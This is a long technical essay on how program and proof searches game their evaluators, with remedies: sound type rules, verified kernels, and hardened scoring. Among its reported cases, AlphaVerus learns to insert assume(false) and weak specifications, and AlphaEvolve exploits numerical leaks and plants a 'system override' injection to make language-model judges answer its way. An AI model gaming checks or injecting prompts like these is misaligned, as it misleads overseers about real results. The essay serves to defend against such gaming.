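| if p₀ then p₁ else p₂ | Δ₀ and Δ₁ | p₀ uses up Δ₀, both branches use up Δ₁, and the two sets share no data point |

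The checker reports a type error for the program that observes a Gaussian data point twice. Both `observe` statements need y, but the first uses it up, and the rule for sequences does not let two parts of a program share a data point. The program that predicts each flip from itself fails because, in `observe(y1, bernoulli(y1))`, the distribution mentions y1 while y1 is still in Δ. Leaving a data point unused is also an error.

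The rules still allow a program to use one data point to help predict another. Suppose a researcher has measured both x and y with some error and wants to predict y from x. The program can observe x first, which adds its value to Γ, and then observe y from a distribution centred on β times x. A forecasting program can likewise observe Monday's value before using it to predict Tuesday's. The checker only requires that the program predict each point before using it, which is impossible if two values are each used to predict the other.

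The restricted language also rejects programs that choose a branch by testing a data value they have not yet observed. Suppose a program observes y from a Gaussian centred on 5 if y is positive, and from one centred on −5 otherwise, both with standard deviation 1. Each branch uses y once, and each distribution has a total of one. But positive values receive nearly all the probability of the first distribution and negative values nearly all of the second, so M is almost 2. The language accepts a program that tosses a coin to choose between two distributions, because the toss does not depend on the data and the result is a proper mixture.

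### Why every accepted program has a total of one

The type checker accepts infinitely many programs, so Karwowski and colleagues prove by induction that M = 1 for every accepted program, which is their soundness theorem. They show that the smallest programs have a total of one and that each way of joining programs preserves this total. The cases follow the rows of the table.

`return` and `sample` use no data. `return` leaves the weight at one, and the probabilities of the values `sample` can draw sum to one. For `observe(x, D)`, Z(x) is the density of x under D, so Z(x) sums to one over all possible values of x.

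These cases require every distribution in the language to have a total of one, which the paper proves separately. Gaussian and coin-flip distributions have that total by standard formulas, and a weighted mixture keeps it because its weights add up to one. To prevent malformed distributions, the language replaces any standard deviation that is not positive and finite with 1, and moves any probability outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end.

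The case for sequences does most of the work. Suppose p₁ uses the data y₁ and returns a value u, and p₂ then uses u and the data y₂. The total for the whole program is

M = ∫ ∫ [ ∫ Z₂(u, y₂) dy₂ ] μ(du | y₁) dy₁

where μ(du | y₁) is the weight with which p₁ returns each value u. The expression in square brackets is the total for p₂ with u held fixed. By the induction assumption it equals one whatever u is. What remains is the total for p₁, which is also one.

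In the coin program, this means adding up the probabilities of the outcomes, starting with the last flip. For any bias p, the two possible results of the third flip have probabilities p and 1 − p, which add up to one. The second flip's probabilities then add up to one in the same way, and so do the first's. This leaves only the total of the uniform distribution over p, which is also one.

The argument fails if the two parts share a data point. The total would then contain ∫ Z₁(y)Z₂(y) dy, and the product of two functions that each have a total of one can have any total. For example, the double Gaussian has a total of 2.82 for one value of σ and 0.28 for another. The argument would also fail if p₁ could call `score`, because p₁'s total could then be anything, or if p₂ could read y₁ or y₂ before observing it, because the bracket would no longer be a fixed number.

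For a branch, the program p₀ picks the left side with one weight and the right side with another. Each side has a total of one, so the weighted sum equals the total weight of p₀, which is one by assumption. A program can assign infinite weight to particular data sets, and the order of integration then matters. To handle this, the proof uses a theory of measures that co-author Sam Staton developed for probabilistic programs in 2017.

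The result depends only on the program's text, so it holds no matter who or what wrote the program. A more capable language model, a longer search or different training data would not weaken it.

### What the search then rewards

With M fixed at one, the score measures something a statistician would want. Let h(y) be the true probability of the held-out data and q(y) the probability that an accepted program assigns to them. The program's average score is the average of log q(y) over data drawn from h. Writing log q as log h minus log(h/q) and averaging gives

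average score = ∑ h(y) log h(y) − KL(h‖q)

where KL(h‖q) = ∑ h(y) log(h(y)/q(y))

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far q is from h. When q and h each sum to one, it is never negative and is zero only if they are the same. The first term does not depend on the program, so a search that maximises the average held-out score also minimises the divergence from the true distribution. For continuous data, integrals replace the sums.

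Suppose the coin is fair, so each outcome has probability 1/8. The fair-coin program scores log(1/8) = −2.08 every time. The program with the unknown bias averages ¼ × log(1/4) + ¾ × log(1/12) = −2.21. The 0.13 difference is the KL divergence between the true distribution and that program's. No program whose outcome probabilities sum to one can average more than −2.08.

Without the restrictions, a program's Z can be written as M times a proper distribution q, as long as M is finite. The average score becomes

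average score = log M + ∑ h(y) log h(y) − KL(h‖q)

The search can now raise its score by improving q or by increasing M. Perfecting the unknown-bias program gains 0.13 nats, while adding the constant gains 9.21 nats without changing the program's predictions. This gain grows without limit as the constant increases.

This also shows how restricting the programs can get around the impossibility result of Skalse and colleagues. If the designer wants predictions as close as possible to the truth, as measured by KL divergence, then the average score of accepted programs differs from the designer's objective only by a constant, so the two rank those programs, and lotteries over them, in the same order.

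### What the theorem leaves open

A program can have the right total and still be a poor model. In the restricted language, a program may set the biases of the three flips to 1, 1 and 0. It then assigns probability one to heads, heads, tails and zero to every other outcome, so M is one. If the search scores programs on that same data set, this program gets zero, the best possible score, by memorising the answer. On fresh flips of a fair coin, it would assign probability zero to seven of the eight outcomes, so its average score would be minus infinity. The KL argument concerns the average over fresh data, so it depends on having data that the search has not yet exploited. It also compares only predictions, so two programs that make identical predictions score the same even if one gives a sensible account of how the data arose and the other gives an absurd one.

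The theorem applies to the exact value of Z, but an evaluator usually estimates Z. Suppose a program draws a mean m from a Gaussian with standard deviation 10, then observes y from a Gaussian centred on m with standard deviation 0.0001. The checker would accept this program. If y is 2, the true Z is 0.039 and the log score is −3.2. A crude evaluator could estimate Z by drawing 500 values of m and averaging the resulting densities. In most runs no draw lands near 2 and the estimate is close to zero. But in about one run in 250, a draw lands within 0.0001 of 2, and the evaluator reports a log score of at least 1.6. The estimates of Z are right on average, but a search that keeps the highest score will select the overestimates. Better inference methods reduce such errors but don't eliminate them. Karwowski and colleagues warn that more flexible models, whose likelihoods are too hard to compute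 exactly, would create new ways to exploit failures of the inference algorithm.

The paper mentions another gap, computer arithmetic, but does not address it. The idealised language uses exact real numbers, but an implementation rounds them. A standard deviation of e^−1000 is positive in exact arithmetic, so the rule for malformed distributions does not apply to it, but standard double-precision arithmetic rounds it to zero. Computing the density at the centre of the distribution then requires dividing by zero, and the result depends on the software.

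An accepted program can even have an infinite Z for particular data. Suppose a program draws s from a standard Gaussian and observes y from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation |s|. Its total is one, yet Z is infinite at y = 0 because the density there grows without bound as s approaches zero. Karwowski and colleagues note that such data sets have zero measure, so truly continuous data would almost never hit one. But measuring instruments round, and rounded data may well contain exact zeros. The KL argument assumes that the held-out data have a density, which rounded data do not.

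*Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) argues that conditioning on data through densities, which is standard in Gen, Pyro, Stan and PyMC, can produce ill-defined programs and inferences that disagree with statistical theory. The restricted language fixes a reference measure for each type of data, so its totals are well defined, but it still conditions on data this way.

The small language also has no recursion, and its proof assumes that every predefined operation on distributions keeps the total probability at one. In a real language, a library would supply those operations, so it would have to be trusted to do this, along with the type checker and the numerical software.

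### Why a sound check must reject some honest programs

The restrictions also reject some harmless programs. One exploit in the paper's collection observed the coin flips a second time, against a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. That distribution has density one at both ends, so the second observation only multiplied the weight by one. The program's real exploit was a `Potential` term. A program with only the harmless repetition would have a total of exactly one, but the single-use rule would still reject it. Similarly, a checker that forbids `score` would reject a program that uses it only to add a term of zero.

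A cleverer checker could accept both of these. But in a general-purpose language, no checker can accept every honest program and reject every hack. To see why, take any ordinary computer program A and build a statistical program around it:

1. Observe the three coin flips honestly.
2. Toss a simulated coin until it comes up heads, and call the number of tosses n.
3. Run A for n steps.
4. If A has finished by then, use `score` to double the weight.

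This program always finishes, except in the zero-probability case where heads never comes up. If A never finishes, the doubling never happens and M is exactly one. If A finishes after ten steps, the doubling happens whenever n is at least ten, which has probability 1/512, and M is about 1.002. Their numerical test would accept that total because its tolerance is 0.05. If A finishes after a million steps, M exceeds one by an amount far too small for any estimate to detect.

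A checker that always gave the right answer could therefore tell whether any program A ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved more generally that no algorithm can decide a property of programs that depends only on what they compute, unless every program has the property or none does. Some statistical programs have a total of one and some do not, so Rice's result applies to this property.

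A sound check accepts no hacks. If it always gives an answer, it must also reject some honest programs, because no such check can separate hacks from honest programs perfectly. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of this for verifiers that answer either "true" or "don't know". They show that a sound verifier can prove every true statement about what programs compute only when all the statements are trivial. To guarantee that no hack is accepted, the evaluator in a program search must treat "don't know" as a rejection.

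A *Technical Perspective* in Communications of the ACM says a designer can work within the limits of Rice's theorem by using a less powerful language, building the property into the language so that every legal program has it, or accepting approximate answers with some false alarms. Karwowski and colleagues combine the first two. Their core language cannot express arbitrary computations, and its type rules concern how a program is written, so a checker can apply them by reading the code. They caution that adding recursion might make even these rules undecidable.

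A search loses less when a restriction rules out one way of writing a model than when it rules out the model itself. Stan programmers often build mixtures by hand with `target +=`, which the restrictions forbid, but the same mixture is legal if the language provides it as a built-in operation. Other models have no legal version. For example, a modeller may give a parameter a flat prior, which treats every number from minus infinity to infinity as equally plausible. Such a prior has an infinite total, so the model has no proper marginal likelihood, Z. Replacing the flat prior with a very wide Gaussian usually makes little difference to the conclusions about the parameter, but the width of that Gaussian affects Z and therefore the score.

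Designers can relax the restrictions, but each new construct needs its own case in the induction. A weighted mixture passes because its weights add up to one, but an unrestricted `score` fails because its case would require every bonus to be zero. A limited form of scoring might pass if the type checker could confirm that e^bonus has a mean of one over the values the program draws. Karwowski and colleagues leave restricted forms of score injection and repeated data use to future work.

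## What does a formal proof of correctness guarantee, and what can still go wrong?

Karwowski and colleagues' type checker establishes one property of programs in one small language. A machine-checked proof can establish almost any property of a program in an ordinary language, as long as someone states the property precisely and a person or program finds the proof. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because a search can discard every program that comes without a proof, including some good ones. The designer still has to decide what the proof must show and which software to trust to check it.

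### Faster versions of the same program

Superoptimisation is the search for the fastest version of an existing program. The original program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one.

STOKE, the system that Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2013) introduced in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, makes random changes to short machine-code programs. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) gives the quantity it minimises:

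cost = wₑ × (mismatch with the original's outputs) + wₚ × (running time)

Take the function f(x) = (x + x) / 2 on a machine with 8-bit numbers. Values run from 0 to 255, and anything larger wraps round, so that 256 becomes 0. The function needs two instructions, an addition and a halving. Suppose the tests use x = 3, 10 and 100, each failed test costs 10, and each instruction costs 1. The search then works as follows:

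1. Start from the original program, which costs 2.
2. Change an instruction at random.
3. Run the tests and compute the new cost. Keep any change that lowers it, and occasionally keep one that raises it, which helps the search to escape dead ends.
4. When a cheap candidate passes every test, ask a symbolic validator to prove that it matches the original on all inputs.

The search will soon try a program that returns x unchanged. It has no instructions and agrees with f on 3, 10 and 100, so its cost is 0. The validator uses a logic solver to check whether any x makes the two outputs differ, and the solver finds 128. For that input f returns 0, because 128 + 128 wraps round to 0, while the candidate returns 128. The search adds 128 to its tests, which raises the candidate's cost to 10. Later it may find `x AND 127`, a single instruction that clears the highest bit. Its cost is 1, and the solver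 can prove that it matches f on every input. A computer could test all 256 values of an 8-bit input without a solver, but a function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, too many to try.

Equality saturation avoids generating wrong versions in the first place. It applies only rewrite rules that already have a proof behind them, and it keeps every version they produce in a compact structure called an e-graph. For the same function, the steps could be:

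1. Put (x + x) / 2 in the graph.
2. Apply x + x → 2 × x, a rule that *Automatic Datapath Optimization using E-Graphs* (2022) uses as its example. The new form joins the old one instead of replacing it.
3. Apply 2 × y → y << 1, which multiplies by shifting the bits one place left, and y / 2 → y >> 1, which halves by shifting them right.
4. Apply (y << 1) >> 1 → y AND 127, which holds for 8-bit numbers.
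5. Stop when no rule adds anything new, and pick the cheapest version.

Each outer operation in the graph refers to the whole group {x + x, 2 × x, x << 1}, so six stored operations represent seven complete programs. The order of the rules doesn't matter, because no rule deletes anything. *egg* (Willsey, Nandi and colleagues, 2020) made the method fast enough for general use.

The user of such a library supplies the rules, so the guarantee depends on those rules being correct. A user might add the rule (2 × y) / 2 → y, which is true in ordinary arithmetic but false on this machine when y is 128 or more. The optimiser would then return x, the same program that STOKE's validator rejected, and no later step would catch the mistake.

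Both methods guarantee only that the new program is equivalent to the old one. If the programmer meant f to return x and forgot about wrapping, the optimised version will contain the same bug.

### When a language model writes the specification too

Most program searches have no correct program to copy. In languages such as Dafny and Verus (a verifier for programs written in Rust), the programmer instead attaches a specification to each function. Here is one in simplified notation, for a function that should return the larger of two whole numbers:

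```
function larger(a, b)
  ensures result ≥ a and result ≥ b
  if a > b then return a
  else return b
```

Suppose a function returns a if a > b and b otherwise, and its specification requires the result to be at least as large as both inputs. The verifier turns the code and specification into two logical claims: if a > b, then a ≥ a and a ≥ b; otherwise, b ≥ a and b ≥ b. A solver searches for numbers that break either claim and finds none, so the function passes.

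Loops are harder to verify because the verifier cannot check every possible number of passes separately. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that users often have to add hints, such as a loop invariant, which is a fact that stays true on every pass. A language model can write these hints freely, because a wrong invariant makes the proof fail and the verifier rejects the program. Kleppmann (2025) makes the same point about proof scripts in *Prediction*. He writes that "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

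A wrong specification offers no such protection. The one above also accepts a function that returns |a| + |b|, which is never smaller than either number but is 8 when the inputs are 3 and 5. The missing clause is `result = a or result = b`. A designer can find gaps like this by testing the specification on outputs known to be right and wrong, in this case 5 and 8.

A program can also pass verification by adding an assumption. The statement `assume(false)` tells the verifier to accept a contradiction, and since anything follows from a contradiction, every claim after it counts as proved. Developers use it temporarily while debugging a proof.

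*AlphaVerus* (2024) describes a language-model system that translated verified Dafny programs into Verus and learned from its own successful translations. When the investigators removed its critique step and ran it on 100 programs from the DafnyBench collection, the system appeared to translate a large fraction of them, but mostly it had learned to write `assume(false)`. A simple rule can ban that statement, and the full system had one. But the model also left small gaps in the translated specifications and produced degenerate translations, which no list of banned words would catch. The investigators concluded that they needed the critique step, in which language models filter out such programs.

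That remedy runs a fallible detector before a sound proof check. Each program that survives has a proof that it meets its specification, but only a model's judgement that the specification is the right one. AlphaVerus could not easily avoid relying on that judgement, because writing the new specification was part of the translation. A search for programs that meet a given specification can do better by keeping the specification outside the evolve block, where the search cannot change it.

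### What Lean's kernel checks

Mathematicians more often use Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. A front end translates what the author writes into a long, very explicit proof object, and a smaller program called the kernel checks that the object has the required type. If the kernel works correctly, mistakes by the front end or by the language model that wrote the proof can't make a false theorem pass.

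Lean can accept a proof that is incomplete. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Lean accepts it with a warning. An `axiom` declaration adds a statement without proof, and if that statement is a contradiction, every theorem follows from it. Lean can list the axioms that any theorem depends on, and most mathematics needs only three standard ones. A proof can use these to treat equivalent statements as equal, to treat related objects as equal, and to choose an element from any non-empty collection.

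If the prover may choose the theorem or its axioms, passing the kernel's check guarantees very little. Lean's developers therefore provide a tool called Comparator, which lets the prover control only the proof, the part the kernel can check. Someone other than the prover writes a challenge file that contains the definitions, the theorem with its proof left blank, and a list of permitted axioms. The prover then submits a solution. Comparator builds it in a sandbox, confirms that the theorem and every definition it depends on match the challenge file, checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, and sends the proof to the kernel.

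For a well-known theorem, an independent statement may already exist. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A reader can know what the proof establishes without reading most of those lines. Anthropic compared the final theorem with a statement already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which human experts maintain.

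### Does the theorem match the claim?

The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, shows how easily even a one-line statement goes wrong. Its example says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false and has no valid proof, and anyone who tried to prove it would probably discover the error. But a search that may either prove or disprove a statement could claim success by disproving this one with three zeros.

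A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can be proved. Suppose the author had required positive numbers but had also required a = b by mistake. The equation becomes 2aⁿ = cⁿ, which has no solutions because the nth root of 2 is irrational. The kernel would accept a proof of this weaker statement that is only a few lines long.

Some searches need a proof only after they have found something promising. Georgiev and colleagues, for example, used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets in spaces where arithmetic wraps round at a prime number p. A three-dimensional space has p³ points, and a Kakeya set must contain a complete line in each of its p² + p + 1 directions. When p = 3, the space has 27 points and 13 directions. An evaluator can check every direction for one prime, but it can't check infinitely many primes, so a high score doesn't prove the result for all of them.

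In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction that seemed to work in general. Google's reasoning system Deep Think then derived a proof and a formula for the size of the set, and AlphaProof formalised the proof in Lean. In four dimensions, the mathematicians had to check the proof by hand. The search and scoring worked in much the same way in both cases, but Lean's kernel guarantees only the three-dimensional result.

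A much larger test of this came in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of them a day later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. The Xena Project reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did.

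This is weak evidence that formal proofs catch such errors, because the three papers share one mistake, and a mistake placed at random would have had about a 55% chance of being in a paper without code.

A paper can also come with Lean code without the kernel having checked its main result. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the Xena Project counts about 38 (13%) where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the accompanying Lean theorem is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which the project's blog calls an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a search that awarded a point for any Lean file that compiles would have wrongly counted these results as verified.

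Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, the Xena Project found that nobody had yet done the necessary tests systematically, although it saw no reason to expect failures.

Reading the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence for a classification, because if a definition described the wrong group, the real group would be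 missing from the list and the theorem would be false. It is poor evidence for the weakened version of Fermat's theorem, because the mistake is what makes the proof possible.

*The Footprint Moved* reports a much smaller audit, in which the website Artificial Wasteland examined 26 of its own Lean files. Six different kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

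A formal proof can also establish a theorem without verifying the written argument that accompanies it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the one in prose. This mismatch does not undermine the theorem, because any proof that the kernel accepts is enough if the formal statement is right, but the Lean proof does not show that the written argument is correct. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so a fully automatic translator cannot remove the need for judgement.

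### Bugs in the checker

A guarantee's trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For a Lean theorem, this includes the statement, the axioms, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the computer that runs it.

In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which was AI-assisted and contained no `sorry`. An independent checker called nanoda also accepted it.

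In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traced the failure to a missing check. Lean lets users define new data types, and in certain nested definitions the kernel dropped some of the parameters before checking them. A user could hide an ill-formed expression in a dropped parameter and use it to prove a contradiction. Nanoda did check those parameters, but the disproof had passed an older version that had a different bug. The developers had fixed nanoda a week before the kernel bug was reported, and they produced a fix for the kernel within an hour of the report.

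How much a second checker adds is disputed. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case of an independent checker catching a soundness error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. Paulson compares a second checker to a spare car, towed behind the first, that breaks down at the same moment. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using an AI system specialised in security, had found several more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. A friendly investigator went looking for these bugs, so they don't contradict Paulson's account of the past, but they show that a second checker can stop attacks that would fool the first.

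The attack on Collatz relied on metaprogramming, in which code generates Lean definitions and passes them straight to the kernel. Some users suggested restricting that feature so that nobody could write the attack. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker can also write the compiled proof files directly or alter the computer's memory. Restricting a language stops an exploit only if every program has to pass through the software that enforces the restriction. In Lean, every proof has to pass through the kernel but not the front end.

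Even when the kernel is correct, other software can mislead the user. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) describes a fault outside the kernel, in the function Lean uses to split text. The fault made a nonsensical few-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear with the marks of a checked proof.

Lean's developers responded by proving properties of the checkers themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can never accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. The official kernel checked that proof, and con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler. Con-ron, a version in Rust, uses a different compiler, so an error would have to affect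 both to go unnoticed. A single command now runs a proof through all the supplied kernels in a sandbox.

This extra checking takes little time, since con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. Mathematicians used it to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026 (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, but AlphaVerus learned to exploit assumptions and weak specifications during an ordinary run. A search doesn't need a rare kernel bug if it can get the same reward by proving something easier, so for now the specification deserves more of a designer's attention than the kernel.

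### What a proof costs

Until recently, labour was the main obstacle to verified software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort behind CompCert, a verified C compiler, at about three person-years. The first verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The project began with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's report (2026), the investigators automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude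 then proved that no input of up to 64 MB could cause a failure.

A proof can cover every possible 64 MB file, which no amount of testing could do. A fuzz test may try billions of inputs, but a file of that size has about half a billion bits, so the number of possible files is vastly larger. Proving correctness for compiled code also removes the need to trust the compiler, because the proof concerns the instructions that the processor will run. The proof relies instead on a mathematical model of those instructions.

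The proofs total about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, according to OpenNET, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. That is about 33 lines per instruction, which would be impractical for people to write. Checking a proof can also take a lot of computing power. When the Xena Project's author tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary machine ran out of memory, and the job needed one with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. A search that scored thousands of candidates could not use that much computing power on each, but it could run the full check only on its finalists.

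The 20 person-years for seL4 and the 123 libraries aren't directly comparable, because the seL4 proof shows that the code does what a detailed description of the system requires, while the library proofs mostly show that nothing crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the library guarantees cover only 239 particular test programs, inputs under 64 MB, and a modelled environment with a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They don't cover an application that calls the same library in a different way or gives it a larger file.

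OpenNET reports that Claude did prove a stronger property in at least one case, showing that the Linux kernel's compression code follows its published standard. That standard existed long before the project, and people had already agreed on it. Most software has no such document. A company can use its tests as a specification, as Anthropic and Theorem did, but the proof then covers only the properties the tests were written to check.

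Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the main constraint becomes the quality of the specification, the model of the program and the assumptions behind both. In their example, an engineer at Anthropic had Claude restate a software toolkit in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. The bugs were real, but a proof about the Lean version applies to the toolkit only to the extent that the two behave alike.

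A program search that required such proofs would have the same gaps. If it evolved an image decoder and accepted any program proven never to crash on inputs up to 64 MB, the fastest accepted program might ignore the file and return a blank image, and its proof would still be valid.

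## How far can the evaluator of ordinary code be hardened?

Few program searches can rely on a restricted language or a proof checker. Most run ordinary Python or CUDA (Nvidia's language for graphics processors), and their designers harden the evaluator by closing loopholes one at a time. Hardening works best on mathematical problems, where the designer can say exactly what counts as a valid answer.

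### Checking a condition at only some points

Suppose a search looks for a function f on the interval from 0 to 1 that starts at f(0) = 1, is never negative and has the lowest possible average. A computer can't test every point, so the evaluator tests 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A program then submits

f(x) = 1 + A(cos(20πx) − 1)

Every test point falls on a crest of this wave, where f is 1, so the function passes. Halfway between test points f is 1 − 2A, and its average over the whole wave is 1 − A. With A = 100 the average is −99, although no valid function can average less than zero.

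A finer grid doesn't help, because a shorter wave will fit it. Random test points are better. They would almost certainly catch this wave, which is negative over about 95% of the interval, but they can miss a narrow dip. If f is negative on one thousandth of the interval, 1,000 random points will all miss that part about 37% of the time, and nothing limits how deep the dip can be.

The evaluator can use a conservative bound to rule out negative values between test points. Suppose f cannot change by more than L per unit of x, and the test points are h apart. Every point is within h/2 of a test point, so if f is at least Lh/2 at every test point, it cannot be negative anywhere. The steepest slope of the wave is 20πA. With A = 100 and h = 0.1, f must be at least 314 at each test point, but its value there is 1, so the evaluator rejects it.

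The bound also rejects some valid functions. With A = 0.4, f never falls below 0.2, but the evaluator requires 1.26 and rejects it. Reducing h to 0.01 lowers the requirement to 0.126, and the function passes. With A = 0.5, the wave just touches zero, which is allowed and gives the lowest average in this family, but no finite grid will accept it. The designer can only get closer to it by using more test points.

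The evaluator must also calculate L itself. It can't do this for arbitrary code, which may behave in any way between two test points. If the program may submit only the coefficients of a fixed set of waves, the evaluator can calculate a safe L from them.

### Repairs to AlphaEvolve's evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues give positivity as their general example of this leak, and several of their 67 problems had similar ones. One problem is to find the fewest triangles a large network can contain, given the fraction of all possible links that are present. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each giving a point on a plot of triangle density against link density. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and gave higher scores for smaller areas under them. AlphaEvolve soon produced an area smaller than the true minimum.

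Two networks show the fault. If a network has two equal groups, with links only between the groups, half of all possible links are present and there are no triangles. With three equal groups, the link density is 2/3 and the triangle density is 2/9 (about 0.222). At a link density of 7/12, the straight line between these points gives a triangle density of 0.111, but the true minimum is about 0.119, so scoring by the line gives the program credit for a network that cannot exist.

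The repair uses two facts about the true minimum. It never falls as links are added, and it rises by at most 3d when the link density rises by d. Each network therefore gives an upper bound on the minimum at every other link density, and the evaluator uses the lowest bound. At a density of 7/12, the two networks give bounds of 0.25 and 0.222, so the evaluator uses 0.222. This is well above the true minimum, and a program can lower it only by supplying a real network with a nearby density. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

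The moving sofa problem has a similar gap, but in time. It asks for the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. The program proposes a route as a list of positions, and a sofa that fits at every listed position might still pass through a wall while moving from one to the next. Tao (2025), in *math discovery at scale*, explains that the evaluator counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. In a three-dimensional version of the problem, this gave a new design a guaranteed volume of 1.81. Georgiev and colleagues estimate its actual volume at 1.84, so the caution lowered the score by less than 2%. The guaranteed volume still exceeds the 1.77 they estimate for the best earlier design.

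The first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried depends on how much a function overlaps with a shifted copy of itself. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration. The runs always ended with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and scored impossibly well. The team say that if they tried again, they would allow only step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width. The overlap of such a function changes linearly between shifts of a whole number of steps, so checking only those shifts finds the exact minimum, even though arbitrary functions could exploit the same check.

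Near-duplicates also caused trouble in another problem, which asks for a convex polygon where every vertex has four other vertices at exactly the same distance from it. Tao reports that the first evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, and AlphaEvolve put many of the vertices in almost the same place. If two vertices are a billionth apart, their distances from any third vertex differ by at most a billionth. The revised evaluator scales the polygon to a diameter of 1 and divides the mismatch in distances by the square of the shortest side, so crowding the vertices makes the score worse. The search then found polygons where every vertex has three others at the same distance, but none with four.

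Rounding can hide a violation too. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ − 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of −1, so a test for negative values would miss the violation. Exact fractions avoid the error but take longer to compute. For a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point evaluator, which they describe as leaky, with a slower one that used exact fractions. Tao also suggests interval arithmetic, which tracks guaranteed upper and lower limits through each calculation.

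Exact arithmetic can narrow the search. In a problem about how often points can lie on lines, the team allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, so that the evaluator could check every case exactly. Some arrangements cannot be drawn that way, so the search could never have found them.

Tolerances are harmless when a theorem justifies them. For example, one problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere without overlapping. The evaluator could accept a total overlap below about 10⁻²⁰, because simple mathematical results prove that an exact arrangement then exists.

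Georgiev and colleagues had less success when the evaluator itself contained a language model. They set AlphaEvolve a puzzle with three guards, one who always tells the truth, one who always lies and one whose honesty depends on the question. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that should always have won the top prize of $110, but they earned only $83 on average because the models made logical errors. Later programs included a message to the guards that a system override required them to tell the truth, and these programs earned the full $110. The exploit could outscore a perfect honest solution because the evaluator undervalued that solution.

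In another game, the program questioned a language model that knew a secret formula and was supposed to answer only simple questions about it. AlphaEvolve found phrasings that made the model reveal the formula. The team then treated any reply other than "yes" or "no" as "yes". This stopped the model from revealing the formula, since one word cannot contain it, but the model still answered many questions wrong.

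### How a slow kernel can look fast

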